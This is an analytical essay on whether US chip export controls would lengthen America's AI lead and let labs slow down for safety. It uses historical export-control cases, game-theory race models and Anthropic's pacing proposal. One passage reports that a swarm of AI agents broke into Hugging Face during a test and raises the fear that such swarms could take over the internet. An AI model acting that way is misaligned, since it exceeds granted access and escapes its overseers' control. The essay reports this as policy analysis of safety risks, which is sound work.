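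Suppose twenty governments consider building a nuclear bomb, and fear of US sanctions stops sixteen. The United States sanctions the other four, and one of them gives up. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of one in four, even though the policy stopped seventeen of the twenty governments.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University cites the fall in new nuclear weapons programmes as evidence for the effect of sanctions. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to start one. There were other changes in those decades, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their effects are hard to separate from those of sanctions. But Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, found his emphasis on sanctions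 convincing.

Kemp says that most states could build a centrifuge, and Miller's findings help explain why most of them have not built a bomb. They held back because of the consequences of angering the United States, not because they lacked parts.

This is hard to apply to China's AI programme, which was well under way before the first chip controls. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014) uses the case of Taiwan to help show that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a nuclear programme that has already begun, but only if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. China does not rely on American protection, and after four years of controls it can hardly be surprised by more. The threat might work better on a third country that is deciding whether to host Chinese data centres.

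Miller (2019) also advised Washington to provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when a country strikes a bargain, but the chip controls come with no such bargain for Beijing.

Economic historians face a similar selection problem. Juhász and Steinwender warn that researchers know less about the many countries that tried to industrialize in the nineteenth century and still have little industry. If Slater had drowned on the way to New York, another mechanic would probably have taken his place in Rhode Island. But in a country without merchants like Brown, a mechanic like Slater might have achieved very little, and nobody would now cite his case as either a failure or a success of British export controls.

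Counting past failures and successes is an unwise way to estimate the odds for AI, because the count depends on which cases are chosen. Lewis selected controls that he thought had damaged American industry, and a defender of controls could just as easily select jet engines. The cases are more useful for working out why some technologies were so much harder to replace than others.

### What makes a delay long, and where AI fits

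Long delays are more likely when a technology depends on tacit know-how, few suppliers can provide it, the best version keeps improving, and the target is short of money or skills. AI chips meet the first three conditions. AI models clearly meet only the third.

#### Tacit know-how

Britain needed only six years to make an atomic bomb because its scientists had already helped to make one, while China needed decades to make a jet engine under licence. Making chips is more like making jet engines. Engineers have to get hundreds of steps right on the same wafer, and much of what they know comes from years of correcting mistakes. Stolen documents would help a Chinese factory, but it would still have to learn to make working chips in large numbers. Chip design depends less on this kind of practice, and Chinese designers have come closer to their American rivals than Chinese factories have.

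A trained model is different because it is a file. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the same model as its developer, given enough chips, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a turbine blade still has to learn to cast it. The thief would not learn from the weights how to train the next model. But Chinese laboratories already know a good deal about training and are only months behind, so they nearly fit the Gillis' description of a rival that is "almost there". A stolen training method, or a few million answers from a better model, may help them more than anyone else.

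#### Few suppliers

Krige and Daniels point out that controls work only if every producer goes along with them, which is easier to arrange when there are fewer producers. India could not find another seller of cryogenic know-how after Russia backed out, whereas the satellite ban went badly because Europe could make the parts itself. The AI chip industry is about as concentrated as any modern industry because it relies on TSMC and ASML.

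Having only a few leading companies helps less when the technology is an AI model, because a copier needs only one careless American company. A Chinese company that loses access to Claude can also switch to a published Chinese model the same day, though that model may perform worse.

#### A technology that keeps improving

Kemp thinks controls on centrifuges were bound to fail, largely because centrifuges hardly need to improve, so an old design is good enough. By contrast, a country that copies last decade's jet engine is still behind.

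Chips clearly belong in the same category as engines. Steady improvement in chips helps the leader stay ahead, but it also makes fixed limits obsolete, as happened to the MTOPS rules when ordinary desktop computers caught up with them. Officials can either keep raising the limit, which lets China have better chips each year, or leave it unchanged and end up restricting ordinary products.

Models improve even faster than chips, but followers also catch up faster. Whether models are more like engines or centrifuges depends on Washington's goal. If it wants to stay ahead of China in AI generally, they are like engines, because an old model loses much of its value when a better one comes out. If it wants to keep China, or anyone else, from ever having a model that can design a dangerous virus, they are more like centrifuges. Staying ahead would not be enough in that case, because such a model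 would still be dangerous after better ones came out.

#### Money and skills

Libya shows that export controls can hinder a state that struggles to run a research programme. China plainly does not have that difficulty, even if its AI companies have less money than the leading American ones.

Money and talent shorten some delays more than others. China built an atomic bomb in four years while it was desperately poor, because it had the right physicists and the government gave them what it could. Although it later became rich, it spent almost 30 years on the WS-15 jet engine. Mauro Gilli told Gady that China had invested more than $20 billion in aircraft engines in a decade without solving the problem, and that some skills take a long time to acquire however much a government wants them. If chipmaking is like making jet engines, more spending will help Chinese laboratories catch up in models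 sooner than it helps Chinese factories catch up in chips.

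## Whether a larger American lead would slow the race

If advanced chips are as hard to copy as jet engines, strict controls could keep the United States well ahead in AI for years. That would slow the race only if a laboratory in either country became more careful as a result. An American laboratory might use the extra time for safety tests, or a Chinese one might decide it could not win and stop rushing. In game-theory models of such races, the American laboratory has much stronger reasons to slow down than the Chinese one.

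### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later ones still draw on. Several teams compete to develop the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

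A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the next team by *Δ*. The follower can overtake only by being less safe than the leader, by slightly more than *Δ*. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, and staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

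*s* = *Δ* / *e*

The leader can be this careful without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing by doing so. It values the leader's success at 0.5, so a 40 percent chance of that success is already worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If export controls doubled the lead to 0.4, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8, and the risk would fall to 20 percent.

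This is the best formal argument for widening the lead, but it assumes that enmity stays the same. The calculation uses the follower's enmity, which for the chip controls is how much Beijing would mind an American success. If the controls doubled the lead but also raised the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would drop back to 0.4 and the risk would again be 60 percent. In this model, controls make AI safer only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase the enmity, and nobody knows how to measure either on such a scale.

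Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and that knowledge can too. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, so published tests that put Chinese models only a few months behind might encourage American laboratories to hurry. But as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. Two governments could hardly agree to go slowly without each knowing what the other was building.

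### Why a follower may keep racing

The 2013 model concentrates on the leader. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look at both sides. Two countries each decide whether to pause, in order to be as safe as possible, or to race towards superintelligence. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that humanity loses control of the AI. The countries' choices depend on four things:

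- the gap in capability between them;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the benefit of winning safely, so that a cost of 3 means a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good;
- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, *σ*.

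Depending on these values, the game has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Leader | Follower | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | pauses | pauses | both fear catastrophe enough to pause without having to trust each other |
| Trust | pauses if the follower does | pauses if the leader does | both prefer a mutual pause, but each worries that the other will race |
| Subversion | pauses | races | the leader will probably win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |
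| Preemption | races | races | both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe |

The formulas behind these outcomes show what would make a follower stop. If it expects the leader to pause, it does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 / *σ*)) × *P* − 1

where *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both countries pause. The leader's condition is the same, except that *P* becomes the follower's chance of winning. A wider gap therefore makes the leader readier to pause and the follower less ready. With a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the thresholds are:

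| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Cost at which the leader pauses | Cost at which the follower pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 0 | 3.6 |
| almost 100% | 0 | 4.2 |

A country hopelessly far behind has to fear catastrophe more than two and a half times as much as one level with its rival before it will stop racing, because racing improves its chance of winning more for each point of risk. A country level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing, at a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. A country with only a 12 percent chance can raise it to 38 percent, at a risk of about 6 percent.

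In this model, a follower stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, while taking away its chips encourages it to race. But a wider lead can make the world safer, because the follower is less likely to win. Suppose both countries rate the harm from losing control at 1. If they are evenly matched, both race, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning, it pauses while the follower races, and the risk falls to about 3 percent.

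Now suppose both governments rate the harm from a catastrophe at 3. Two equally matched countries that trusted each other could then keep to a mutual pause, with no risk of catastrophe. But if the leader had an 88 percent chance of winning, the follower would race even if the leader paused, and the risk of catastrophe would be about 6 percent. So a wider lead helps when governments are not very afraid of losing control, but it can prevent a mutual pause when they are.

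These numbers come from a game with one decision and no budgets. A real government with almost no chips might well give up, since racing costs money it could spend elsewhere. The 15 percent is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven people who built the model also work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But anyone can try other values in their formulas, and the follower's threshold rises with the gap whatever the values are, as long as winning brings some advantage.

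Reducing the prize would do more to stop the follower. If the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, a distant follower would pause at a cost of 2.6 instead of 4.2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the payoff for deploying AGI first as

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *S* the share that goes to the country that finishes second, *π* the chance that the AI behaves as intended, *D* the damage if it does not, and *I* the investment. Suppose *V* is 100, *D* is 50 and *I* is 10. If the winner keeps all the value, deploying is worthwhile once the AI is at least 40 percent likely to behave as intended. If the second country gets 30 percent of the value, that threshold rises to 50 percent. A promise to share the benefits could therefore make both sides more willing to wait, but Beijing is unlikely to believe such a promise from a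 government that is trying to keep it as far behind as possible.

The remaining way to stop a follower is to convince it that the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of advanced AI, which 28 countries signed later that year. China was one of them, but most of the other evidence is American or European, so it is of little use in judging what Xi Jinping and his advisers fear.

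### Amodei's plan to spend the lead

A larger American lead would slow the race only if somebody decided to use it that way. The most prominent plan for doing so comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

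Two developments over the summer persuaded Amodei. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination may be illegal. Third, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

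Amodei thinks that until there is such an agreement, democracies can slow down for safety only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. To give them more room to slow down, he wants that lead kept "as large as possible", and he asked policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

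A larger lead would let the United States slow down for longer before China caught up. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed of development while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 14 months. In that time the United States makes seven months of progress instead of 14, so using up its whole lead gives it seven extra months for safety work. If stricter controls had first widened the lead to 13 months, the same slowdown could have lasted 26 months and given it 13 extra months.

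Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. But in his second essay he put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That would usually allow a delay of one year at most. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure would be enough, but only if the country used its entire lead. China would then draw level just as AI became most dangerous, which is the situation Amodei most wants to avoid. The United States cannot use its lead to slow down for safety and also keep that lead as large as possible.

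The United States could lose less of its lead by slowing down if Chinese companies slow down when American ones do. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and saves energy in the slipstream. It considers two kinds of American slowdown. If laboratories accepted limits on their computing power or on their use of AI for research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If they kept building at full speed but held finished models back for longer, they might lose none of it. A six-month delay would leave Chinese laboratories without new American models to learn from for six months, and ChinaTalk estimates that following the Americans is worth about six months to them.

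Delaying the release of models would give testers more time, but it would not slow the growth of AI's abilities inside the laboratories. Curbing distillation, as Amodei wants, should make Chinese models fall further behind, but it would also make their developers less dependent on American progress, so an American slowdown would hold them back less. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that copiers can harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, Washington should not count on getting the full benefit of both a longer lead and a Chinese slowdown that matches its own.

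At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and he wanted Washington to hold firm on export controls while it sought an agreement with China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Amodei also backed the three China bills now before Congress, on chip sales, chip tracking and chipmaking tools. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, which would leave more room to slow down under existing controls.

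The outline includes a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. If the next generation of models were delayed by the full wait each time and Chinese laboratories did not slow down, a seven-month lead would last about three generations. In practice it would last longer, since people could keep working on the successor during the wait.

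### How large a lead is enough

Amodei's proposal assumes that a government with a comfortable lead would be willing to give up some of it. President Trump's answer gives little reason to expect that. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he and the heads of several leading companies signed a voluntary accord on safeguards, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord, as described in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, sets no limit on the speed of AI development. At the signing Trump said there would be a winner and a loser and "you're probably not going to have a second place".

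Trump opposes slowing down because America is winning. David Sacks, formerly his adviser on AI, was against it because America might soon lose its lead. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". If officials see a lead of any size as a reason to hurry, a longer one will not persuade them to slow down.

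On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, heard from several people that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing its AI development. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that, in effect, they thought a larger lead was always better.

Qian thinks the obstacle to slowing down is psychological. Whatever tests of AI models show, opponents of slowing down can always point to something else that China has more of. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though it lacks the chips to turn that power into AI. Some cite its pool of researchers, though of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Export controls could double China's lag in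 AI without reducing its electricity generation, so much of this anxiety would remain.

Her argument leaves open the possibility that some lead would be enough. She talked to a limited number of people, and officials might feel differently if the lag were three years instead of seven months. But without a target, nobody can say when the controls have succeeded. If Washington decided to keep six months in reserve and use the rest for safety, a seven-month lead would allow one month of delay, and a 13-month lead would allow seven. If it raised the reserve every time a good Chinese model came out, safety researchers would never get the extra months.

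The usual ways of extending a lead include speeding up American AI as well as slowing China's. Qian lists export controls alongside pushing American AI forward, even by letting it improve itself. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed in August the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Speeding up would bring forward the dangers that the extra time was supposed to address, so only slowing China can give safety researchers more time.

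To Beijing, Amodei's plan looks like an attempt to keep China down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to curb China's AI and exclude it from global governance. State media had a point, even though they would probably have attacked any plan from an American company that has accused Chinese firms of copying. Amodei wants China to join an eventual agreement on pacing while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, so China would be agreeing to slow down while behind.

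Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. A lead protects Americans from Chinese AI, but it protects them from American AI only if they use the extra time to make it safe.

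### Whether China is racing to AGI

The limit Amodei describes applies only if Chinese laboratories would keep going at full speed while American ones slowed down. Rendall and colleagues, like other critics of the controls, doubt that China is racing, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* described China's strategy in November 2025 as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts models one or two years behind America's and hopes to make up for the lag by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than the United States does. The post infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise the lag would alarm them far more. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips also suggests that it does not put the race above everything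 else.

Both observations have other explanations. A country without enough chips has to follow, so China's strategy under the controls does not show what it would do with more chips. Distrust of Washington may also explain the refusal of the H200. Some Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this announcement as a reason to reject a moratorium. But companies announce ambitious goals to attract investors and staff, and Alibaba does not decide Chinese policy.

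Support for a race is more open in the United States than in China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. No comparable Chinese document is publicly known, though the Chinese government is more secretive and could have one.

On balance, China seems to be competing hard in AI without yet racing to AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the first official talks with China, told NDTV that both countries see AI as one of the most important areas of competition, if not the most important. This gives China good reason to build chips and models, but it does not require a laboratory to skip its safety tests. Nobody has published good evidence on whether Chinese laboratories skip safety tests because they fear American laboratories.

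If China is following the United States rather than racing it to AGI, the United States could slow down somewhat with the lead it already has, because China would then have less to follow. An aggressive campaign to extend that lead would also be riskier, since it might convince Beijing that it needs to race. But Chinese intentions could change within months if a Chinese laboratory came close to AGI or if Chinese leaders became convinced that it was near. Amodei is right that a plan for pacing should not rely on China's present lack of interest.

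### The race between American companies

The leading American laboratory's closest rivals are also American. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so each has less time to slow down before an American rival catches up than before a Chinese one does.

Under Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, the highest safety level a leader can choose before a rival tries to overtake is its lead over that rival divided by the rival's enmity. Suppose an American leader is 0.1 ahead of an American rival with an enmity of 0.5 and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1. The limit is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for the American rival and 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 for the Chinese one. The nearer American company sets the lower limit, so pushing the Chinese company further back would not raise it.

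The result is different if American companies mind one another's success much less. With an enmity of 0.2 between them, the American rival would allow the leader a safety level of 0.5, but China would limit it to 0.3. Controls that pushed China back to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.5, after which the American rival would set the limit again. Chip controls can therefore help only while China is the rival that worries the leader most. In late 2026 the most worrying rival is probably another American company, at least commercially.

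Anthropic has shown how little one company can do alone. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also bars the use of any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over China, but almost half of Anthropic's lead over its nearest American competitor if that competitor is three months behind.

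The competitors did not wait. Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expressed support for the September essay. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its executives had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. The releases show that a company can endorse pacing without slowing down itself. They do not prove that Google cut corners, since it may have tested the models thoroughly.

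Anthropic is also part of this race. Amodei hopes other companies will copy one that behaves responsibly, and says this works best if that company is in front. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's push to be among the leaders makes its rivals hurry towards superintelligence too, and that the safety standards it spreads are still far too low.

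A law could slow all the American laboratories together and leave their order unchanged. The United States could then use its lead over China to slow down, whereas a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the idea "Skynet with a press office", after the machine villain of the *Terminator* films. He argued that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the proposal is too weak and wants to ban superintelligent AI outright. Congress has not passed either measure. The China measures that may go into this year's defence act would restrict chips and chipmaking tools, but would not limit how fast American laboratories develop AI.
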